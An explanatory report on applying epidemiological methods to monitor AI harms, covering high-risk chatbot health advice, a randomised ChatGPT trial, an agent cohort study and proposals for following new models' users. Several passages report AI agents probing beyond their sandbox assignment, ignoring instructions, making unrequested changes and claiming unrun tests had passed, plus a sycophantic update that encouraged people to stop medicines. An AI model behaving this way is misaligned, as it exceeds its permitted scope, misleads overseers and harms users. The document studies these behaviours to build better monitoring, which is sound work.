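The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and the researchers still found the rise after adjusting for topic and country. The share was lower with GPT-5.2, though they had only 30 to 282 conversations per country with that model. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

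Comparing the same people removes many differences between users, but people may ask riskier questions as they come to trust a chatbot. The scoring method could also raise the share of conversations counted as high-risk. Suppose 3% of replies are high-risk, whichever model writes them. The chance that a conversation includes at least one is then 14% with five replies and 31% with 12. If newer models encourage longer conversations, more conversations will count as high-risk even though the replies are no worse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations as a possible reason, and claim only that risk did not fall as ChatGPT improved.

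#### From a bad reply to an injured person

A high-risk rating applies to ChatGPT's reply and does not show that anyone was harmed. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been near someone with the disease. The parent may have followed the advice or taken the baby to a clinic anyway. Even without screening, the baby may not have been infected.

If 1,000 people receive high-risk replies, 300 follow the advice, and 10 of those become ill when they otherwise would not have, the rate of harm is 1%, even though every reply was unsafe. The real rate could be far higher or lower, and researchers cannot determine it from the conversations alone. People can also come to harm after a reply that looks safe, for example if they misunderstand it.

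The Senegalese malaria study could link overdoses to symptoms because nurses had recorded both. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have data equivalent to the dose but none equivalent to the symptoms. The support group's accounts describe what happened to people, but the researchers could not check what the chatbot had told those people.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose donated conversations as a prototype for monitoring AI health advice after a system is released. These conversations would work well for finding faulty advice that a developer can correct, and researchers need no access to the company's systems. To find out whether anyone was hurt, researchers would have to go back to the users and ask.

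### Assigning people to different chatbots

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, collected both conversations and outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked paid American volunteers to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

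Random assignment prevents people's own preferences from deciding which chatbot they use, which can change the results. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic checks on 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which used the same checks, they were most common in text.

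The ordinary conversations probably differed because people choose voice and text for different purposes; someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, will usually type. A researcher who had only these conversations could easily have concluded that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. The trial gave people set tasks and specially configured voices, so it does not prove the opposite for everyday use, but it shows that comparing ordinary voice and text conversations is an unreliable way to measure the effect of voice.

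#### What happened to the trial's participants

After four weeks, participants who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. Both comparisons adjust for how long people talked to the chatbot each day.

Adjusting for time spent talking weakens the benefit of random assignment. People assigned to the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text, so the time was partly a result of the assignment. Comparing people in both groups who talked for six minutes a day means comparing typical voice users with unusually talkative text users, who may have been lonelier from the start.

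Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, only 981 (39%) completed it. The researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, sent too few messages or did not keep to their assigned version. Random assignment makes the groups similar at enrolment, but the people who remain can differ between groups if one version bores or upsets more people than another. Analysing everyone who enrolled would avoid this problem, but the researchers would need answers from people who had stopped taking part.

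Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. These are the trial's most worrying findings, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Phang and colleagues found a similar link between very high use and dependence among ordinary ChatGPT users, using a survey with 4,076 responses. The link is therefore less likely to be peculiar to paid volunteers, but the ordinary users also chose how much to use ChatGPT and whether to answer the survey.

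#### What a four-week trial leaves open

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. They could have tested this by including a group that used no chatbot.

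Participants in the trial also talked to ChatGPT very little, for 5.3 minutes a day on average, whereas the median in the Ash study was about 84 minutes. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. If harm comes from heavy use over many months, this trial was unlikely to detect it. In the 64 support-group accounts that included the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, and only about a quarter involved five months or less.

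A trial of this size also could not rule out rare harm. If none of the 981 people developed delusions, the true risk over four weeks could still be as high as about 1 in 330, by the rule of three. Even a risk a thousand times smaller would mean about 2,700 cases among 900 million users.

Finally, the results apply to a particular version of GPT-4o. The paper is dated 25 March 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it acknowledged had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. By February 2026, people in the four-country study had used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The name "ChatGPT" stayed the same through all these changes. A drug company that changed a tablet's ingredients this often would have to repeat its trials.

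## A cohort study whose members are AI agents

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), Jiang and Colditz enrolled AI agents rather than chatbot users. An agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by using tools, for example to open files and run commands on a computer. Jiang and Colditz wanted to know what agents do as they work, and whether some habits lead to trouble later. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, is about AI's effects on people's health.

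Jiang and Colditz based the design on the Nurses' Health Study, an American cohort whose investigators have recorded nurses' habits and illnesses since 1976. Colditz co-wrote its 1988 analysis of smoking and stroke, which covered 118,539 women. For each of two studies, Jiang and Colditz chose one habit and one outcome in advance instead of recording every kind of event.

### One model, many agents

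Many agents can run on the same model. Suppose two of them receive the same task, and only one makes a mistake and writes a warning in its notebook. Each reads its own notes at the next task, so the two may then behave differently. Jiang and Colditz therefore count each agent as a separate member of the cohort and compare its model to a person's genes.

| | Nurses' Health Study | Agent cohort |
|---|---|---|
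| Member | One woman | One agent |
| Recorded at entry | Age, weight, existing illnesses | Model, its size and version, the agent's set-up |
| Time scale | Years | Tasks completed |
| Exposure (the habit of interest) | Smoking | Something the agent does without an instruction to do it |
| Outcome | Stroke | An event defined in advance |

The investigators measure time in tasks because some models can do much more work in an hour than others. Each agent starts with an empty notebook and is under observation from its first task, which makes this an inception cohort. If an outage or a usage limit stops an agent early, the investigators censor it, meaning they count only its tasks up to that point. This never happened in either study.

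The investigators assign the tasks but not the habit because, they argue, an agent told to be curious shows only that it is obedient. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) illustrate the problem in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one, and told some agents to act as a child or an elderly person. Among agents that gave in early, 54% of the "children" explained it as impulse or craving, compared with 19% of the "elderly". The agents gave reasons that suited their roles, and those reasons may have little to do with how the agents behave without a role.

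### Two habits and what followed them

Both studies used nine models from five developers. The agents analysed epidemiological data in a sandbox, a closed computer environment built for the purpose.

In the safety study, the exposure was opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require. The agents knew which files were part of the task and had no instruction to open or avoid the others. Jiang and Colditz call this behaviour "curiosity", but do not infer intention from it. The outcome was "probing", which means going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the task folder or trying something the environment blocks.

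In the reliability study, the exposure was checking the data before choosing how to analyse them, for example by confirming that body measurements were in the right units. The outcome was a wrong or missing answer.

| | Safety study | Reliability study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 106 |
| Tasks per agent | 18 | 20 |
| Tasks with the exposure | 23% | 76% |
| Tasks with the outcome | 641 of 3,600 (18%) | 631 of 2,120 (30%) |
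| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.96 (1.08 to 3.55) | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) |
| Exposure, earlier and later tasks | 32%, then 19% | 83%, then 68% |
| Outcome, earlier and later tasks | 17–19% throughout | 31%, then 29% |

The odds ratio of 1.96 compares agents that had already opened an unnecessary file in the current task with agents that had never opened one. It adjusts for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had run. If an agent that had never opened such a file had a 2% chance of probing at its next command, an otherwise similar agent that had opened one would have a chance of about 3.8%.

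The order of events determines whether an agent counts as exposed. An agent that opens an unnecessary file at its fifth command and probes at its ninth is exposed. An agent that probes at its third command and opens the file at its fifth is not, because the file cannot have led to the probing. Doctors' notes rarely record timing precisely enough for this check.

In the reliability study, the odds of a wrong or missing answer were 0.82 times as high for each standard deviation of extra checking in previous tasks. For an agent with a 30% risk, one standard deviation more checking would mean a risk of about 26%.

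### Two hundred agents or nine models?

Patients in a cohort of 200 each have their own genes, but the roughly 200 agents in the safety study ran on only nine models, about 22 agents to each. The study therefore resembles one of nine large groups of identical siblings who had the same education.

Probing was concentrated in certain agents. If every task had carried the same independent 18% risk of probing, about 97% of agents would have probed at least once. Only 72 agents (36%) did, in about nine of their 18 tasks on average. Jiang and Colditz do not rank the models or give results for each one, but three of the nine models would supply roughly 72 agents if the groups were equal.

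The reliability study gives a more direct indication. When two agents on the same model worked on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Jiang and Colditz correctly cite this as evidence that agents on the same model differ, but about 42% of pairs would have split this way if wrong answers had fallen at random. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between the two agents' results, though some of it must come from tasks that were easy or hard for every model.

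Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.70 between the errors of agents on the same small model. If *N* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, they provide as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4, and adding more hardly helps. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, 40 agents were worth no more than 1.5. Their agents answered questions with two options, so the figure may not apply to probing. If it did, the 200 agents would be worth about 13 independent ones for estimating how common probing is. The margin of error on the 36% would be about 26 percentage points instead of 7.

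Even different models are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models from the same company. Some of the nine models must have shared a developer.

#### What adjusting for the model leaves out

Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model, which removes average differences between models in how often their agents probe. They also allowed for similarities among one agent's tasks. But they calculated their margins of error as if two agents on the same model were otherwise independent.

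Suppose that on one model, agents that open an unnecessary file nearly always go on to probe, and that on the other eight there is no connection. The combined odds ratio could still be 1.96, but it would be a poor guide to a tenth model. The published interval does not account for this kind of variation between models. Its lower end is 1.08, so a standard error about 13% larger would make the result compatible with no association. For the reliability result, an even smaller increase would be enough.

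Treating each model as one cluster would be more cautious, but nine clusters are too few for the usual method to work well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters and warns that tests on 11 to 20 models give false alarms 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A better check would be to repeat the analysis nine times, leaving out a different model each time. Jiang and Colditz plan to release the full logs on publication, which would let other researchers do this. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the studies yet.

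How much this matters depends on the question. For someone who uses only these nine models, 22 agents per model may be enough. For a claim about AI agents in general, another 200 agents on the same models would add little, while 20 more models would add a lot. The same is true of tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) shows that the interval from pooling a model's repeated runs on the same coding problems should be about twice as wide if researchers want to generalise to new problems.

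The problem is even harder when agents interact. *Emergence World* (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Because each agent's actions can affect the other nine in its world, the study has closer to five independent observations than to 50.

Because agents on the same model are not independent, investigators may need only a few of them to find a fault that comes from the model itself. But finding no fault is less reassuring for the same reason. If none of 3,600 independent tasks had a certain failure, the rule of three would put the risk below 1 in 1,200. If the failure affects either all the agents on a model or none of them, and none of nine models shows it, up to 28% of models could still have it.

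### Did the agents change, or did the tasks?

Jiang and Colditz conclude that agents gradually stopped opening unnecessary files but kept probing at about the same rate. With each additional task, the odds of opening an unnecessary file fell by 12%.

However, every agent received the same tasks in the same order, so we cannot tell from this study whether the agents learned from their notes that the extra files were useless or the later folders contained less interesting files. The reliability study has the same problem. Agents checked their data less often over time, yet made slightly fewer errors. If checking prevents errors, the later tasks may have needed less of it, or the agents' notes may have helped in other ways.

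Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show that such a trend can be misleading. They had an agent work through 1,867 emails from an employee of Enron, the American energy company, as it approached collapse. Unsafe replies increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory of earlier emails, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

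The researchers then tested each agent on the same set of requests using copies of its memory saved at different points. They also ran every request with no memory. This time, unsafe replies that came from the memory generally became more common as it grew, although the increase depended heavily on how the memory worked. Drug investigators cannot make this comparison, because they cannot copy a patient and erase one copy's past. Jiang and Colditz could have used the same method, or simply given each agent the tasks in a different random order.

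Eighteen short tasks is also a short time to follow an agent. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the success rate of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, fell from 100% on a four-step task to 7% on a 16-step one. A longer task is a different challenge from another separate task, so this result does not contradict the slight improvement in the reliability study. But results from one kind of follow-up may not carry over to the other.

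### How much probing could anyone prevent?

Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing agents from opening unnecessary files could prevent 25% of probing (95% interval 5% to 38%), or about 160 of the 641 cases. The usual rough formula for such a fraction is

share of cases that followed the exposure × (1 − 1 / risk ratio).

With a ratio of 1.96, the second part is 0.49, so we would expect this estimate if about half of the probing came after an agent opened an unnecessary file. The reliability study would have had an estimated 7% fewer wrong or missing answers (interval 0% to 14%) if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did.

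Both figures assume that the habit causes the outcome, as Jiang and Colditz acknowledge. In the safety study, being stuck could instead cause both behaviours, because an agent whose first commands fail may start to look around, first in its own folder and then outside it. In that case, locking the extra files would not help. The adjustments for model, task and number of commands do not account for whether an agent was stuck.

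Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open, but this could even raise the count of probing, because their definition includes trying something that the environment blocks. An agent that tried to open a locked file might move into that category from the other without behaving any differently.

Epidemiologists relied on cohorts to study smoking because they could not assign people to smoke. This constraint is much weaker for agents. Investigators could leave the unnecessary files out of the folder for a random half of the agents and compare how often each half probes. They would not have to tell any agent to be curious, so the objection about obedience would not apply.

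Engineers at Meta have run a trial of this kind on working agents. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 29% of almost 43,000 coding sessions involved misbehaviour such as ignoring instructions, making unrequested changes or getting stuck in a loop. They built a system that detects these problems and sends the agent a correction. After a single correction, 91% of agents recovered, but some would have done so anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a 15-day trial in which the system was active for a random half of the traffic. Agents in that half had fewer failed tool calls, and engineers had to step in less often.

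### Complete logs and incomplete definitions

The computer recorded every command, so the investigators had no missing tasks and none of the non-response that the Southampton unit had. Even if an agent fails badly, the log still contains its last command.

The investigators still had to decide what to count. "Probing" covers both glancing at the contents of another folder and using private information, which is far more serious, so the total of 641 does not show how many cases were worrying.

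Jiang and Colditz checked their automatic scoring rules against a separate language model, which agreed on 98.4% of tasks for probing, and a human reviewer, who agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample. Full agreement on 50 tasks is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. A more important limitation is that these checks show only that the rules identify probing as the protocol defines it, not that the definition captures the behaviour that leads to harm.

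Because the investigators fixed the outcomes in advance, they could also have missed an unexpected problem, as doctors did with practolol. But the logs remain, so someone who thinks of a new outcome later can score all 3,600 tasks for it, whereas a green form that doesn't mention dry eyes can't show whether the patient had them.

### Outside the sandbox

Jiang and Colditz say that their results show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. In ordinary work, people seldom give an agent a list of the files it needs, and a mistake can affect real customers or systems. There is therefore no reason to expect probing in 18% of everyday tasks.

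Public reports of accidents cannot supply the figure for everyday use either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects published incidents involving agents, but like spontaneous reporting it has no denominator, and its compilers warn against using it to estimate how often incidents happen.

Logs from real use have a denominator. *TraceDance* (2026) collected about 252,000 sessions with two agent systems and defined 28 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that software had passed a test that the agent never ran. It included only behaviours that could be located in the recorded events. This makes scoring more reliable but excludes harm that appears after the session, such as a fault that customers discover a month later.

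Even a very large set of logs can lack the information needed to judge an agent's actions. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers more than 28 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The records often omit the prompt that started the agent's work. The prompt sometimes appears elsewhere in the log, but it may be hard to extract reliably. Without it, researchers can see that an agent opened a file but not whether somebody had asked it to.

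## How the first users of a new AI model could be enrolled and followed

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts of harm and called for studies that follow chatbot users forward in time and relate any harm to the release and updating of particular models. No developer, research institute or regulator is known to run a programme that enrols a new model's first users for this purpose. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes a wider lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

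The closest known work by a developer is Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of people who use its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It also linked their answers to usage data from their accounts, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic* (2026). Life satisfaction hardly changed, but people's confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports a fall of 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, three times the overall fall.

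Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the fall. Young people may have been moving from university to work, but the study couldn't test this because it had no non-users for comparison. The company is planning a study of young people that will include non-users.

All the participants were prevalent users, meaning they were already using the AI when the study began. Only 28% completed the second survey, and those who had cut down their use were more likely to drop out. Because the surveys were six months apart, Anthropic also could not have told which of several model changes came before a change in someone's life.

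### The steps of a possible programme

A programme for new users could borrow most of its steps from medicine. The middle column of the table is a proposal that nobody has tested on an AI model, and details such as the timing are debatable. The right-hand column gives precedents.

| Step | Proposed programme for a chatbot | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A university unit that the developer does not control | New Zealand's monitoring programme |
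| Enrolment | A random sample of accounts, before the first message to the new model | WHO's clinics, which enrol patients at treatment |
| Baseline | Events in the past three months, and use of other chatbots | Questions about the week before malaria treatment |
| Record of use | Model version and time spent, from the developer's logs | Anthropic's linking of surveys to accounts |
| Event questions | After two weeks, six weeks, three months and six months | Lareb's duloxetine study |
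| Serious events | An interview with a clinician, and records if the person agrees | The English unit's second questionnaire |
| Publication | Serious signals at once, full results on a fixed date | New Zealand's early warnings to its regulator |

The operator would need to distinguish people who are new to the chatbot from people who are new only to the model. A student who has just opened her first account and an accountant who has used earlier models for two years may both start using a new model on the same day, but the accountant is a prevalent user of the chatbot. The operator could enrol both groups and analyse them separately.

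#### Enrolment and consent

The developer would select accounts at random, so that it couldn't choose satisfied customers, and invite their users to enrol when they first opened the new model. Enrolling people before their first message would prevent them from deciding whether to join based on how the conversation went. In the COVID-19 vaccine study, people may have decided based on how their vaccination went.

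Many people would still decline, and those who accepted might be more worried or more enthusiastic about AI than those who declined. The developer could give the operator summary figures for everyone invited, such as their age groups and average time spent using the chatbot. If participants used the chatbot twice as much as the others, the operator could adjust for that. But these figures would not show whether participants also had more illnesses or crises. To find out, the operator would need to choose a small random group of people who had declined and try much harder to reach them, for example by offering a larger payment for one short interview.

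Participants would give separate permission for questionnaires, use of their account data and access to their medical records. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) took a similar approach in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They contacted people a year after an experiment with chatbots and asked for consent to a new survey and to linking its answers with the earlier ones.

To protect privacy, the developer would send the model version and minutes of use under a random code, and would never see anyone's answers about health. The operator would not routinely need the text of conversations, but after a serious event it could ask the participant to donate the relevant ones.

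#### Questions at the start

The baseline questions have to be ready before the first person enrols. Van Swearingen and colleagues added questions on age and gender after their study of the mental-health chatbot Ash had begun, and had this information for only 91 of the 1,284 participants. They could not say how well the group represented Ash's users as a result.

The first questionnaire should also measure the outcomes that the operator will ask about later. Suh and colleagues followed up 114 adults and found that those with stronger motives for using AI tended to report more problematic use a year later, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. But the study measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

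#### Questions about events

At each follow-up, the operator would ask whether anything important had changed in the person's health, work, money or relationships. It would then ask about particular events, such as a hospital admission, a job loss, a large financial loss or the end of a relationship. Improvements would also count as events, as they did on the green form. The operator would not ask whether the chatbot was responsible.

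*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers state what would count as an adverse change and why, and that they distinguish between a system's behaviour, people's use of it and the eventual outcome. For example, a chatbot repeatedly agreeing with a man's suspicions about his wife is behaviour, and the man starting to consult it every night is a change in use. The outcome is what happens to him and his marriage, which the logs may not show.

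Rates per conversation are also hard to convert into rates per person. A study of nearly 1.5 million Claude conversations found a distortion of reality in about 1 in 1,300, according to dpa-AFX's *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* (2026). If each conversation carried that risk independently, a person with 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one case. The researchers could not tell how many cases led to real harm.

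### Who could play the doctor's part?

An English GP knew which drug a patient had taken and could look up most of what happened afterwards. With a chatbot, this information is scattered. The developer knows how much someone uses it, their doctor may know about an illness, and only a relative may have noticed that they no longer leave the house. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that usage data and feedback go only to the companies, which treat them as commercially sensitive. He suggests that researchers could monitor health records instead.

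Records of hospital admissions and deaths would be especially useful for people who stop replying. The operator already knows which model each person used, so the records need not mention a chatbot. But they would not include a lost job or a broken relationship, and many health systems keep their data separate. For this reason, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Google employees, describes monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal.

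Participants would therefore have to be the main source of follow-up information. At enrolment, each could name a friend or relative for the operator to contact after two missed questionnaires. This would help the operator follow participants who had become too ill or suspicious to answer, though people with nobody to name may be at the greatest risk.

Clinicians working for the operator would do the part of the doctor's job that requires judgement. They would interview anyone who reported a serious event and ask about other possible causes, whether the person had stopped using the chatbot and, if so, whether the problem had eased. The clinicians should not know which model the person used until they have graded the case.

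### Agents whose mistakes affect other people

A user's answers reveal little about harm to other people. If a company's AI agent cancels the wrong customer's order, the employee who started the task may never find out. The company's log would show the cancellation but might not show that it was a mistake.

The organisation that uses the agent is best placed to report such events. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that collects clinicians' feedback on software that writes up appointments. The feedback might show that the software makes mistakes when patients must take medicines on a schedule. The hospital does not own the software, but it can change how staff use it and press the supplier to correct it.

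A monitoring programme could enrol organisations the way it would enrol clinics. Each organisation would register an AI agent when the agent started work, and record its model, its permissions and how many tasks it completed. Every month a named employee would report complaints, corrections and losses, including those that affected people outside the organisation.

Organisations would have reasons to leave out embarrassing events, so the operator should also contact some of the people affected. Suppose a clinic's agent rebooks 20,000 appointments in a month, and staff learn of 20 errors from complaints. The operator contacts 1,000 randomly chosen patients and finds that 10 received the wrong time. That suggests about 200 errors among the 20,000 bookings, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 370, which would mean the clinic knew about only one error in ten.

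Enrolling users from customer lists would miss people harmed by someone else's use of the model, such as those who receive fraudulent messages written by a chatbot. To study these harms, investigators would have to survey the general public or rely on reports from victims.

### Choosing a comparison group

The easiest comparison is with people who started using the previous model shortly before the new one came out. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied how people use Claude. For one project, Anthropic set up a similar comparison by sampling coding sessions from before and after a model release for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This design doesn't delay anyone's access to the new model, but the first people to try it may differ from the earlier group. Exams, holidays or news about AI could also change what people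 report.

Giving a randomly chosen group of users access later would remove most of these differences. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues mention staged rollouts as a common step before a general release. If the developer chose the first group at random, the operator could ask both groups the same questions over the same months. It would have to count everyone in their assigned group, even those who never opened the new model, because leaving them out would mean comparing enthusiastic early users with everyone who had to wait.

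However, companies are unlikely to hold back a popular model for long. They might accept a month's delay, but that would reveal little about harm that takes six months to develop.

A third option is to compare each person with their own earlier period, which suits existing users better than new ones. New users may start at a bad time in their lives, as they may have in the Ash study, and any later recovery would make the chatbot look protective. When a company chooses the date on which existing users move to a new model, their personal troubles don't determine the timing. The English unit had the same advantage when manufacturers changed the formulation of two asthma inhalers.

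The best arrangement would probably combine these. A random delay would give a reliable comparison for the first month or two, and each existing user's earlier period could then serve as the comparison for the rest of the six months.

Comparing heavy users with light ones would be a poor substitute, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. In the MIT trial, heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, but an updated report found no significant effects of the chatbot versions the researchers assigned, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*.

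### How many people would have to take part?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. It argues that monitors should decide in advance how large a change matters and how often they are prepared to be wrong. The proposal covers models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis, and excludes chatbots, but making these decisions in advance is also useful when following the first users of a new AI model.

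Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people on the previous model have a certain serious event within six months, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 4 in 1,000 on the new one. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks, the number of completed responses needed in each group is

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

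This gives about 11,740 people per group. About 23 people in the group using the previous model would have the event, compared with about 47 in the group using the new one. If only 37% complete the study, as in the Character.AI survey, the operator would need to enrol about 31,700 people per group.

The requirement grows quickly when conditions are less favourable:

| Situation | Events per 1,000 in the two groups | Completed responses per group | Enrolled per group at 37% |
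|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 and 4 | 11,740 | 31,700 |
| 30% of the comparison group use a rival product that causes the same harm | 2.6 and 4 | 26,300 | 71,000 |
| Half of those given early access never use the new model | 2 and 3 | 39,200 | 106,000 |
| The comparison lasts one month instead of six | 0.33 and 0.67 | 70,600 | 191,000 |
| The event is common anyway | 20 and 22 | 80,700 | 218,000 |

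In the last row, the new model harms the same number of people as in the first, but the operator needs almost seven times as many participants to detect the harm. The programme should therefore concentrate on unusual and serious events, such as a first episode of psychosis.

The operator would also test many kinds of event. If it tested 50, it would need a significance threshold of 0.1% for each to keep the risk of any false alarm at about 5%. The basic case would then require about 25,500 completed responses per group. Alternatively, the operator could keep a 5% threshold for each kind as a first screen, expect two or three false alarms, and investigate each excess through interviews.

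The developer of a popular chatbot should have little difficulty finding enough users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025. Two groups of 31,700 would together be about 1 in 13,000 of those users. If one in ten accepted, the developer would have to invite about 1 in 1,300.

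#### Why a larger cohort cannot make up for missing answers

Enrolling 31,700 people per group instead of 11,740 would yield enough replies, but differences in who replies could still bias the results. At the rates in the example, about 63 people in the first group and 127 in the second, who use the new model, would have the event. Suppose 37% of people reply, except that those who had the event on the new model are only half as likely to. The operator would then hear of about 23 cases in each group, and the results would not show that the event was twice as common on the new model.

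Money is better spent on persuading people to reply. Suh and colleagues paid participants $20 for a survey that typically took 19 minutes, and 114 of 149 (77%) completed it a year after the experiment. These people had already taken part in a five-week study, so they were probably more willing to reply than most. A large programme that achieved the same response rate would need to enrol only about 15,000 people per group. Paying $20 for each of 23,480 completed questionnaires would cost about $470,000 per round, not counting staff or interviews.

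### Updates that nobody announces, and people who use several chatbots

A developer can change a chatbot during follow-up without telling its users, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues describe complaints that the updated model had encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and supported conspiracy theories.

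If the developer supplied the exact version that each person used on each day, the operator could at least match events to updates. People would also have to give the date of each event, because a six-month total would hide a short-lived problem. Even then, a cohort of this size would probably have missed the effect of the April update. At a rate of 2 events per 1,000 people over six months, 11,740 people would have about one event a week, and doubling the risk for a single week would add about one more.

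An update that stays in place for months is more suitable to study. The operator could start a new comparison at each large change, but if the company changed the model every few weeks, no version would be followed for long enough. The study would then measure the effects of the whole product over that period, which could still be useful but would not show which change to reverse.

Many participants would also use other chatbots. To account for this, Suh and colleagues asked how often people used each platform, and a monitoring programme could repeat the question at every follow-up. If people in the comparison group use a harmful rival, a real effect is harder to detect, as the table shows, but this seldom creates a false one. The operator should keep following people who disliked the new model and moved to a rival, because a problem that begins after they leave may still come from the months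 when they used it.

### How much control the developer would have

Only the developer can draw a random sample of accounts or say which version someone used, so the operator would depend on its cooperation. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic paid for every run of its analysis tool and reviewed every group of results for quality and for users' privacy and safety before sharing it. Checking for personal details is reasonable, but a company that also judges quality could hold back unwelcome results. Anthropic says the pilot would be challenging to expand.

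A contract could limit this power. It might give the developer two weeks to point out anything that identified a user, but no right to delay or alter a finding. The operator would publish its methods and list of events before the model's release, and its results on a fixed date even if it had found nothing. Otherwise the public would probably hear only about reassuring studies. Several companies should pay into a fund for the work, so that no single company could end it by withdrawing.

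A company can refuse to sign a contract. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that linking incident reports to usage data could show which safeguards a model needs. It cites the FDA as a precedent, since the FDA can use its monitoring to add a warning to a drug or remove it from the market. A regulator with similar powers could require a developer to supply the sample, which would be more dependable than relying on the developer to agree.

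### Collecting individual reports instead

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which would be much cheaper. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report what happened, and an administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for an AI system in mainstream use that met their definition.

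It is essentially spontaneous reporting with a firm commitment to analyse the results. Dai and colleagues contrast two American schemes to show why that commitment matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to banks, which must answer each one, but they know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in the complaints. VAERS, the national system for reports about vaccines, is used to look for reactions that occur unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in people vaccinated against COVID-19, researchers used these reports to show that the extra risk was mainly among younger men.

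Public complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw the April update quickly, but the update's fault affected all kinds of users and was easy to show in an amusing screenshot. Accounts of delusions posted on Reddit at around the same time did not lead to such a rapid change. They were harder to explain, and Dai and colleagues suspect that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than thousands of similar complaints.

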